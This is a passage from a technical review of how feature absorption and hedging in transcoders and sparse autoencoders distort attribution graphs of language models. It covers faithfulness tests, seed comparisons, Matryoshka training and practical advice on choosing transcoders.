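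Hedging creates error edges, but it can still raise the completeness score. At the return-statement token in the hedging example, $T$ reads "in a function" and $U$ reads "in a return statement". If the dictionary's only latent were a clean one for "in a function", $f_v$ would be 1 for $T$ and 0 for $U$. With the hedged latent, the values are 0.86 and 0.36. If $T$ and $U$ matter equally to the output, hedging raises the average $f_v$ from 0.50 to 0.61, and the whole gain comes from a misattributed edge.

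The replacement and completeness scores can detect computations that the latents can't reproduce. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used MEMIT, a method for rewriting a chosen fact in a model's weights, and then built graphs for the edited model with the old CLT. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06, because error nodes had to supply what the old latents could not. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts that the edit had not changed. Absorption can occur without leaving anything for the error nodes to supply, so these scores may miss it.

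### Ablating latents in the graph

Interventions provide stronger evidence because they involve the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much each later latent's activation changed. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the influences in the graph was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. Few pairs of latents had a large influence in the graph and no effect in the model, or the reverse.

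So the graphs predict which latents affect which others. But the test can barely detect absorption, because it ablates only active latents and removes each one's entire output. As explained earlier, ablating an absorbing latent has the effect its graph predicts, so a dictionary with absorption could also have a high correlation.

### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test. They made the same small change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects in later layers. At a single token, they added a latent's encoder vector, a random direction, or the effect of changing an earlier latent. They kept the attention patterns and error terms fixed but let inactive latents switch on, which matters here because the change can then activate a parent latent that was inactive.

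One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, the error can't be lower than $1-0.8^2=0.36$, even if the replacement model's response has the best possible length, so most of the error came from the response's direction. Over further layers the errors compounded, and the response's length could become badly wrong as well.

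Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. The CLTs for the 18-layer model ranged from 300,000 to 10 million latents, or about 18,000 to 590,000 per layer, with roughly the same L0. Wider dictionaries have more absorption and less hedging, so we would expect this trend if absorption were more harmful than hedging.

However, a wider dictionary also has more room for latents that memorise one common input, and a wider CLT for shortcuts that skip a step of the computation. The larger CLTs also trained for more steps at a lower learning rate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model lacks the original's normalisation, which would rescale a growing perturbation. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, so CLT shortcuts are probably not the main problem, but the other explanations remain possible.

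Averaging over many perturbations would also dilute the effect of absorption, because absorption distorts the response to only some of them. In the Python example, strengthening the "def" signal or removing the "return" signal changes the absorbing transcoder's output exactly as it changes the MLP's. But removing "def" changes the MLP's output and not the transcoder's, and doubling "return" adds one feature to the MLP's output and two to the transcoder's, so the two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.71. To blame absorption for the trend, researchers would need to show that the extra error occurs on tokens with a child feature and lies along the parent's direction.

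### When an ablation changes which latents are active

An ordinary attribution graph depends on the assumption that the same latents stay active after an intervention. In the margin study cited earlier, Li tested this assumption on pairs of SAEs, not transcoders, for adjacent layers of Pythia models, a family of small open language models. Most of the SAEs used a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ latents with the highest encoder scores at each token and sets the rest to zero. The public SAEs had 32,768 latents, of which 16 or 32 could be active at each token.

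A latent's margin is how far its own score would have to move for the latent to switch on or off. For an inactive latent $j$ with score $p_j$, the margin is

$$\mu_j=p_j-\theta_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the lowest score among the active latents. The closest inactive latent was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below this cutoff, while the cutoff itself was 6% to 15% of the highest score at the token. It is therefore unsurprising that zeroing one latent changed the next layer's active set in 74% to 89% of cases. When the set did change, the latents that switched accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

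The activation rule makes a big difference. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, an ablation moved at least one latent across zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the change. A ReLU latent's activation rises gradually from zero, whereas a TopK latent's jumps from zero to about the cutoff. Many transcoders use JumpReLU, which also makes activations jump, so they may behave more like the TopK SAEs, though Li did not test this.

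The study compared two ways of predicting activations after an intervention. Both start with the same linear prediction $\widehat{\Delta p}$ of how the scores will change. If $z$ stands for the original activations and $P$ keeps only the latents that were active originally, the predictions are

$$\hat z_{\text{standard}}=z+P\,\widehat{\Delta p},\qquad \hat z_{\text{margin}}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(p+\widehat{\Delta p}\big).$$

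The standard graph keeps the old active set, while the "margin graph" selects the top latents again. The table gives the median error after zeroing one latent, as a fraction of the true change, so predicting no change would score 1.

| SAE pair | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| SAEs trained for the study, Pythia-70M | 0.842 | 0.050 |
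| ReLU pair, Pythia-70M (deduplicated data) | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The margin graph predicted the SAE more accurately than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model less accurately. Li wrote each graph's predicted activations for the first pair back into Pythia-70M and measured the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with its subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits with the margin graph and 0.146 with the standard graph. The margin graph's error was also higher than the 0.237 logits from predicting no change.

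This happens because many of these switches are near-ties. When one latent barely overtakes another, the SAE swaps one decoder vector for another, although the model's state has hardly changed. In the model, the SAE's reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but the experiment held that error fixed. Much of the switching therefore reflects how the SAE represents the model's state, and the model's computation changes much less.

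### Could a silent parent switch on?

Absorption should produce another kind of switch. In the Python example, removing the "return" signal raises the score of $F$, the silent latent for "in a function", from 0 to 1. A standard graph can't show this because it has no node for $F$. A margin graph keeps the scores of inactive latents, so it would contain the inhibitory edge from "return" and predict that $F$ switches on. This is an inference from the theory. Li did not study absorption or look for parent latents.

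The published numbers suggest that parents switching on were at most a minor part of what happened. Among the TopK latents that switched, the activation typically moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as the score, as we would expect from near-ties. For $F$, both would rise by 1, giving a ratio of 1. The verb experiment supports the same conclusion. When $F$ switches on and the absorbing latent $R$ switches off, the net effect is correctly to remove only "in a return statement". If such switches were common, selecting again should have improved the prediction of the model's output.

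Ablating ordinary latents may also be a poor way to activate a parent latent. If both dictionaries absorbed the same pair of features, the edge from the earlier child latent to the later parent latent is zero, so ablating the child latent leaves the parent's score unchanged. The parent latent activates only if an intervention removes the evidence for the child feature and keeps the evidence for the parent feature.

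Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for important inactive latents among those that a single ablation would activate. With a TopK dictionary, most of that list would probably be latents that only narrowly missed the top k. Keeping only the latents whose scores rose by about as much as their activations should remove many of these.

### Graphs from different seeds

If an edge describes the model, a dictionary trained from another random seed should contain something equivalent. To test this, we need to know which latents correspond. Li trained pairs of SAEs on the same two layers of Pythia-70M from several seeds and tried two ways of translating one seed's graph into another's. One matched each latent with at most one counterpart. The other wrote each encoder or decoder vector of seed A as a combination of a few vectors from seed B. If $D$ and $E$ hold the decoder and encoder vectors and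 $J$ is the Jacobian between the layers, then

$$D_A\approx D_BM,\quad E_A\approx NE_B\quad\Rightarrow\quad W_A=E_AJD_A\approx N\,W_B\,M ,$$

where $W$ is the matrix of all edge weights before multiplication by activations, and $M$ and $N$ contain the combinations.

Measured by squared weight, one-to-one matching reproduced 0.22 of the graph, and combinations of latents reproduced 0.57. Nearly half of what one-to-one matching missed was therefore present in the other seed, but with the weight divided differently among latents. A single counterpart could fit only a fifth of the decoder vectors.

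Absorption would contribute to this mismatch if it occurred between a pair of features in one seed but not in the other. The absorbing child's decoder is the sum of two clean decoders, so a positive combination can reproduce it. But the absorbing parent's encoder is the clean parent's encoder minus the clean child's, which requires a negative coefficient, and Li allowed only positive ones. Some of the missing 43% could therefore be due to absorption, though the experiment can't separate it from other differences between seeds.

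Attribution graphs lose further information because they include only active latents. For edges between seed A's active latents, combinations of all of seed B's latents reproduced 0.85 of the graph, while combinations of only B's active latents reproduced 0.47. Adding back the tenth of B's inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Two graphs can look very different because a few latents fell just below the cutoff in one of them.

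*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in a larger study of SAEs. Many individual latents did not recur across seeds, but the low-dimensional spaces they spanned did. The latents that did not recur had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms. An absorbing latent can also look like a detector for one rare word, but the "short" latent in Gemma had a strong effect, so instability alone wouldn't identify absorption.

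Researchers often match latents by their decoder vectors, but this can hide absorption because absorption leaves the parent's decoder vector unchanged. A parent that fails to fire on some of the child's tokens because of absorption would still perfectly match a parent without absorption. Comparing the effects of ablating each latent is safer. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this with SAEs for two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A matched pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most a quarter of the squared first effect. Depending on the model, layer and width, 12% to 70% of pairs passed.

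That threshold would still allow a fair amount of absorption. Suppose the second parent latent is inactive on a fraction $q$ of the tokens where the first is active, and the two are otherwise identical, with the same strength on every token where they are active. The normalised squared difference at the layer of the ablation is then $q$. If later layers preserved this ratio, the pair would pass even if absorption had made the second parent inactive on a quarter of those tokens.

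### Comparing widths and types of transcoder

Researchers do not seem to have varied a transcoder's width or L0 and compared the resulting edges. Zhuo and colleagues varied both for their CLTs but reported only the effect on reconstruction. Doubling the width reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents reduced it by about 9%. Lindsey and colleagues plotted replacement scores against L0 for many transcoders, but these scores don't show whether the graphs contain the same edges.

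The closest evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who counted how many transcoder latents had a strong match in another seed. Matched latents accounted for 29.6% of activations in transcoders with about 32,000 latents and 13.7% in those with a million. More than three quarters of these matched activations came from latents that copy neurons. If the same percentages held independently at two layers, both ends of an edge would have a match about 9% of the time in the narrow transcoders and 2% in the wide ones, so very few edges could be compared one by one.

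Any such comparison also needs a baseline, because edges can change even when the dictionary doesn't. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found SAE circuits in Gemma 2 2B from sets of example prompts, then repeated the search with new examples. The overlap between the two sets of edges (the number in both divided by the number in either) was 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another. Steering vectors built from the circuits barely changed, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, so stable behaviour is weak evidence that the edges are stable.

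For the prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). For the "telephone" prompt, the replacement scores were 0.37 with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 with a CLT, but completeness was almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.80. Path length could explain most of the gap in replacement. If every node on a path has the stated completeness, multiplying along the path gives $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$ and $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$. This calculation is rough because the path lengths come from another prompt, but it shows that a CLT can score higher simply by having shorter paths, and unfaithful shortcuts also shorten paths.

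Per-layer and CLT graphs can also suggest different mechanisms for the same prompt. The researchers who found CLT shortcuts in a Boolean network also examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph combined latents for forms of "sell" with general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the general latents and looked like a memorised lookup from the prompt's tokens. Suppressing the general latents made the model predict "selling" instead. On an invented licence, suppressing them shifted the predictions toward participles such as "publishing" and "printing".

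This experiment suggests that the CLT graph left out something the model uses, but doesn't show why. A shortcut could have skipped the general latents, or a latent specific to the licence could have absorbed them. The researchers also accept that the model may actually use a lookup. The two dictionaries came from different research groups, so they probably differed in more than the number of layers their latents write to.

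### A test that could separate the causes

None of these experiments controls the evidence for the parent and the child separately. The Python example suggests one that would, because "def" and "return" are different tokens. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Choose an MLP that writes "in a function", and train per-layer transcoders on it at several widths, such as 4,000, 32,000 and 256,000 latents. Use several seeds at each width and keep L0 the same throughout. The seeds show how much edges vary at a matched width, and per-layer transcoders rule out CLT shortcuts.
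2. Train linear probes for both features on the MLP's input and output. Use the parent's output direction $\mathbf p_{\text{out}}$ as the target in every graph, so that the edge from latent $s$ is $a_s\,\mathbf d_s\cdot\mathbf p_{\text{out}}$. With the same target for every dictionary, nobody has to match latents in later layers.
3. On tokens inside return statements, measure how much of the target's input comes from each latent and from the error node.
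4. Remove the parent's evidence from the MLP's input and keep the child's. Measure the target's input from the real MLP and from the transcoder, with the error term fixed and the latents free to switch. Repeat the step with the child's evidence removed, and again with a random direction of the same length as a control.

If the target's input starts at 1, the theory predicts the following results after the parent's evidence is removed.

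| Explanation | Main source of the target's input at the start | Real MLP | Transcoder | Effect of greater width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean latents | Parent's latent | 0 | 0 | None |
| Splitting | Specific latents that read the parent's evidence | 0 | 0 | More common |
| Absorption | Child's latent | 0 | 1 | More common |
| Hedging | Blended latent, with an error edge | 0 | About 0.1 | Less common |
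| Lookup inside the model | Child's latent | 1 | 1 | No clear prediction |
| Parent's latent just below the cutoff | Error node | 0 | 1 | Depends on L0 |

Removing the child's evidence is a further check. Under absorption, the parent's latent should switch on because its score rises sharply. If the parent's latent had merely been below the cutoff, it might also switch on when another latent drops out, but its score would hardly change. Under hedging, the blended latent was already active, and the target's input from the transcoder should fall to about 0.7 while its input from the MLP stays at 1.

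Real cases will probably fall between these extremes. Under partial absorption of strength $\delta$, the transcoder's value should fall to $\delta$ when the parent's evidence is removed. If the child's latent is the main source, the transcoder's remaining value minus the MLP's estimates how much of that latent's edge is misattributed. Absorption can explain a width trend only if this difference grows with width by more than it varies between seeds.

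The main difficulty is that removing a direction may give the MLP an input unlike any in its training. A more natural version of the test would use code fragments that contain a return statement but not the start of the function. A model trained on many such fragments may have learned to treat "return" alone as evidence of a function. The MLP's value would then stay above 0, and part of the edge from the child's latent would be correct.

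## Experiments that change how the dictionary is trained

If absorption removes true edges from a graph, a graph built from a transcoder trained to absorb less should include those edges. Researchers could test this by changing how they train a dictionary and comparing the graphs before and after. So far, they have found ways to reduce absorption in SAEs and some ways to limit hedging, but they have rarely built graphs from the improved dictionaries.

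### Why changing the width isn't enough

Dictionary width is easy to change, but widening the dictionary reduces hedging at the expense of more absorption. In the Python example, the edge from "return" to the "in a function" latent should be 0, but hedging makes it 0.29 in the narrow dictionary and absorption makes it −1 in the wider one. If a graph changes when we switch to a wider transcoder, at least one of the graphs is wrong, but we don't know which.

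The stated width can also overstate how many latents are in use, because some never fire. In the JumpReLU CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, 41% of the latents had not fired in the last 8.2 million tokens of training, which left only about 19,000 of the 32,768 in each layer in use. In their TopK CLTs, about 3% were dead.

A cleaner test would keep the width fixed and change the loss.

### Matryoshka training

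Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a loss of this kind. They named it after Russian nesting dolls, because it trains several SAEs inside one another. For Gemma 2 2B, each training step works as follows:

1. Encode the input once and choose the active latents from the full dictionary of 65,536, as in an ordinary SAE.
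2. Reconstruct the input from the active latents among the first 2,048 only, and record the squared error.
3. Add the contribution of the next group of latents and record the error again. Repeat this for the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536 latents.
4. Add up the five errors and update all the weights to reduce the sum.

If $\mathcal M$ is the set of nested sizes and $\hat{\mathbf x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

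$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big(\|\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}_m\|^2+\lambda S_m\Big),$$

plus a term that revives dead latents. $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents, which is zero if a TopK rule sets the sparsity.

The word "short" again shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the inner dictionary and the "short" latent is only in the outer one. The input is $\mathbf p+\mathbf c$. With a clean parent latent, the inner dictionary writes $\mathbf p$ and has a squared error of 1. With full absorption, the parent latent is off, so the inner dictionary writes nothing and its error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the input perfectly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss, while reducing an L1 penalty counted at both levels by only about $1.59\lambda$, or 0.16 if $\lambda=0.1$.

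A little partial absorption would still lower the loss, because the amount it adds to the loss grows with $\delta^2$, while the amount it removes grows with $\delta$. Ignoring hedging, the loss at $\lambda=0.1$ is lowest when $\delta$ is about 0.1. A later latent that reads "starts with S" would then get about a tenth of its input from the "short" latent.

The order of the latents also affects absorption. If the parent and child latents are both among the first 2,048, every nested dictionary contains both, and nothing in the loss discourages absorption. Choosing new nested sizes at random for each batch can separate such a pair some of the time. Bussmann and colleagues tried random sizes, but fixed sizes did slightly better on their Gemma evaluations.

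### How much absorption it removes

In a toy model with a tree of 20 features, an ordinary SAE's parent latents switched off when their child features were present, while a Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed on. Bussmann and colleagues saw the same difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she" and "girl". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on the name "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Sue", one for "Lily", and a general latent for female names that fired on both.

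On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had a first-letter absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It also had less splitting, with an average of one latent per letter instead of three. However, it explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

But the improvement isn't always this large. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 comparison, a Matryoshka SAE's full absorption of first letters was no lower than BatchTopK's 21.4%. Its mean absorption on the ten concept families was lower, at 46.4% against BatchTopK's 55.2%. The two studies used different models, widths and sparsities, so we can't tell which difference matters most. Someone who trains a Matryoshka transcoder should measure its absorption instead of assuming a tenfold reduction.

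### The inner dictionaries hedge

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are prone to feature hedging because they are narrow. The first level of the Gemma Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where Chanin and colleagues measured the most hedging.

The outer latents can hide this hedging. Suppose the inner dictionary, trained as if it were alone, has only the hedged latent $H$ from the Python example, and the outer dictionary adds a latent $R$ for "in a return statement". On a return-statement token, $H$ still sends 0.36 to the later latent $U$, which reads "in a return statement". $R$ now supplies the remaining 0.64, which came from the error node before $R$ was added. $R$ also sends −0.19 to $T$ to cancel $H$'s excess input there. The error node is then empty, although more than a third of $U$'s input comes from the wrong latent. Error edges still show the mistake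 only on tokens where "in a function" is present alone.

This is the worst case, because training normally adjusts the inner latents to suit the outer dictionary as well. Suppose the parent's latent reads only the parent and has activation 1 whenever the parent is present. Let $q$ be the probability of the child given the parent, and $w$ the weight of the inner loss relative to the outer one. The outer child latent can correct the parent's output on child tokens but not on the others. The amount of the child's direction in the parent's decoder that minimises the weighted loss is then

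$$x=\frac{wq}{w+1-q}.$$

For $q=0.15$, this gives 0.15 if only the inner loss trains the parent's latent, 0.08 if the two losses have equal weight, and 0.03 if the inner loss has a quarter of the weight. On a token where only the parent is present, $x$ is also the size of the false edge from the parent's latent to a later latent that reads the child.

### Balancing the two errors

Chanin and colleagues used this kind of weighting to balance absorption against hedging. They multiplied each level's loss by its own weight:

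$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}w_m\Big(\|\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}_m\|^2+\lambda S_m\Big).$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary Matryoshka training, and making only the outermost weight nonzero gives an ordinary SAE. Absorption and hedging can be balanced because absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it.

They tested the idea in a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, each present 15% of the time when the parent was. The inner dictionary contained only the parent's latent. This latent showed absorption when the inner dictionary's loss had a weight of 0, and hedging when it was trained on that loss alone. At a weight of 0.25, absorption and hedging nearly cancelled, and the SAE, which was initialised at the correct solution, stayed close to it.

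The balance was worse when the children had different frequencies. With conditional probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, the best single weight was about 0.17, and the parent's latent still slightly absorbed the rarest child and slightly hedged the most common one. In a graph, the same latent could therefore have a false negative edge from the evidence for one child and a false positive edge from the evidence for another. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave this to future work.

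Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with five nested levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, kept absorption low and beat both an ordinary SAE and an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including detecting a concept with a single latent and removing one concept without disturbing others. However, larger multiples did better on another test of concept removal, and they could not explain the disagreement. They judged the balance by these tests, not by the hedging degree, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less hedging.

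### Choosing a higher L0

L0 may be a better setting to adjust than width, because a low L0 made both errors worse in the SAE experiments. Raising L0 should therefore reduce both, though setting it too high causes blending of its own.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that needs no labels to help choose an L0 for a language model. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors. Blended latents share directions, so the average should rise when L0 is wrong. The check should also detect some absorption. For example, two latents that write $\mathbf p+\mathbf c_1$ and $\mathbf p+\mathbf c_2$ have a similarity of 0.5, even if $\mathbf p$, $\mathbf c_1$ and $\mathbf c_2$ are all perpendicular.

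The experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For both models, the average similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and SAEs near that point were also the best at detecting known concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Checking similarity is better for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the best one, because the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often while others still fired too rarely.

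These numbers don't transfer directly to transcoders, because representing one MLP's output may take fewer latents than representing the whole residual stream. A higher L0 also makes graphs bigger. In a 26-layer model, an L0 of 200 per layer gives 5,200 latent nodes for each token before pruning, compared with 260 at an L0 of 10.

For CLTs, Zhuo and colleagues tested how the split of a fixed number of active latents between layers affects graphs. When the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base shared 360 active latents instead of having 10 each, the replacement score rose by 0.04. Most of layers 10 to 22 used 12 to 14 latents, and the last layer used 0.9 on average. Sharing latents helps where reconstruction is hardest, but it doesn't necessarily make edges more accurate. Reconstruction got worse in all of the last nine layers, and latents in earlier layers supplied part of the last layers' output. Some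 of the increase in the score could therefore come from edges that skip late steps of the computation.

The CLTs with TopK rules also started with 3,600 active latents, and the number fell to its final value over the first quarter of training. The toy experiments on L0 also support starting training with a high L0.

### Latents with several directions

A more radical change is to give each unit several directions. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SAEs in which each unit is a group of six encoder vectors and six decoder vectors. At each token, the 20 groups with the largest activation vectors stay on, and the loss has no sparsity penalty within a group. A separate penalty lets a group use fewer than six dimensions when fewer are enough.

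Grouping directions removes one incentive for absorption, because if "starts with S" and "short" are in the same group, writing both uses no more active groups than writing one. On GPT-2 Small, full absorption of first letters was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for the best single-vector SAE. On Mistral-7B it was 4.4%, compared with 17.0% for an existing SAE. For concept families, mean absorption on GPT-2 fell to 23.9%, about half the Matryoshka SAE's score. However, the family comparison favours the groups because it credits a whole group with anything that its six directions write. The first-letter scores are stronger evidence because they treat each direction separately.

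The groups reconstructed the model's activations less well, and their activity was harder to predict from a short description. They also don't fit the usual definition of an edge. An edge between two groups is a matrix, because each of six directions can affect each of six others. To get one number, let $\mathbf h_t$ be the target group's input vector, $\mathbf a_s$ the source group's activations, $D_s$ its decoder vectors and $E_t$ the target's encoder vectors. We could then use

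$$A_{s\to t}=\frac{\mathbf h_t^\top}{\|\mathbf h_t\|}\,E_t\,J\,D_s\,\mathbf a_s .$$

These edges add up to $\|\mathbf h_t\|$, which determines whether the target group stays on, apart from any bias. A graph built this way could represent the circle of digits in the addition example as one node. But if "Dallas" and "Texas" shared a group, the graph would no longer show which of them promoted "Austin". Dalili and Mahdavi studied the residual stream, so their results don't yet show how such a graph compares with an ordinary one.

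### What we know about transcoders

To adapt Matryoshka training to a per-layer transcoder, we only need to use $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf x)$ as the target at every level, but the result would be harder to interpret. If an early MLP stores first letters word by word, the small inner dictionary still has to summarise its output in a few general latents. It would probably learn a "starts with S" latent that fires on "short", even though the MLP has no general mechanism. The edge from that latent would look like a repaired absorption error but would be wrong. To test a general edge that appears after Matryoshka training, we would therefore have to intervene on the MLP's input and check that the new graph predicts the response better than the old one.

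A direct comparison of graphs from Matryoshka and ordinary transcoders is hard to find. The closest public resource is the set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The paper mentions Matryoshka training for its SAEs but doesn't say separately whether its transcoders used it. It gives no absorption or hedging scores, and it lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting.

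The collection has per-layer transcoders for every layer of five models, with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers of each model also have transcoders with about 64,000 latents and with L0 targets of 50 and 150. The two smallest models also have CLTs. All of these come with and without a skip connection, which is a linear map from the MLP's input to its output.

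McDougall and colleagues compared graphs for one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", by counting the latents needed to reach a given share of the total influence. CLT graphs needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoder graphs, and skip connections reduced the number for both. A graph with its influence concentrated in fewer latents is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Absorption also concentrates influence because it replaces two active latents with one, and CLT shortcuts concentrate it too.

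The way the team initialised its CLTs may have contributed. They started from latents of single-layer dictionaries. To avoid choosing the same concept at several layers, they excluded the later latents whose encoders had the largest dot product with the decoder of a latent they had already chosen. Apart from the activation and normalisation, that dot product is also the weight of a direct edge between the two latents. The rule would therefore remove redundant copies, such as a chain of Copenhagen latents, but it could also remove a real next step in the computation. Training could restore such a step, but in a related multi-layer dictionary the decoders stayed fairly close to their starting directions.

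Skip connections have a better theoretical case. In the Python example, the MLP copies the signals from "def" and "return" without mixing them, which a linear map can do exactly. If the graph treats the skip connection as one of the frozen linear routes, "def" gets an edge of 1 to $T$ and "return" gets none, with no latent that could absorb or hedge. However, this layer then no longer has an "in a function" node to label. Real MLPs are also only partly linear, and a linear map fitted to a nonlinear function can pick up correlations of its own. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports lower absorption scores for skip transcoders, which is weak evidence for the theoretical case.

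Shabalin and Piotrowski report that some of their own changes to training could induce absorption and splitting. A simpler change was to initialize each encoder vector near the input direction of one of the MLP's neurons. With this change, the share of latents whose encoders resembled a neuron's input direction rose from 11% to 92%, and training converged faster. This initialization ties the latents to the model's own neurons, including those that respond to several features.

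### Choosing a transcoder today

A user has reason to avoid very narrow transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against expansion factors below 4, which seems to mean fewer than four latents per neuron. Each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, so the 16,000-latent transcoders would be too narrow by this standard and the 256,000-latent ones wide enough. They base their advice on how well latents match neurons, but the SAE evidence on hedging also supports it. That evidence doesn't justify choosing the widest transcoder available, since absorption tends to increase with width.

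Gemma Scope 2 offers L0 targets of 10 and 100 for every layer. The target of 100 is easier to defend, at least for someone who can work with a larger graph. A skip connection is also a reasonable default because it improves reconstruction and may leave less for the latents to absorb.

Per-layer transcoders are the safer choice for questions about the order of steps in a computation, because CLTs can skip steps that the model actually performs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found another warning sign in two public CLTs, where the latents that wrote most strongly to later layers resembled the model's neurons least, though they call this result preliminary.

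The evidence for Matryoshka training is strong enough to justify trying it on a new transcoder, with less weight on the inner levels, but not to justify trusting a graph just because its transcoder was trained that way. The existing Gemma transcoders offer two widths, two L0 targets and an optional skip connection, so a user can build up to eight per-layer graphs for one prompt. An edge that appears in only one graph needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. Even an edge in all eight could be wrong if every transcoder absorbed the same feature, so important edges should also be tested by intervening on the real MLP's input.
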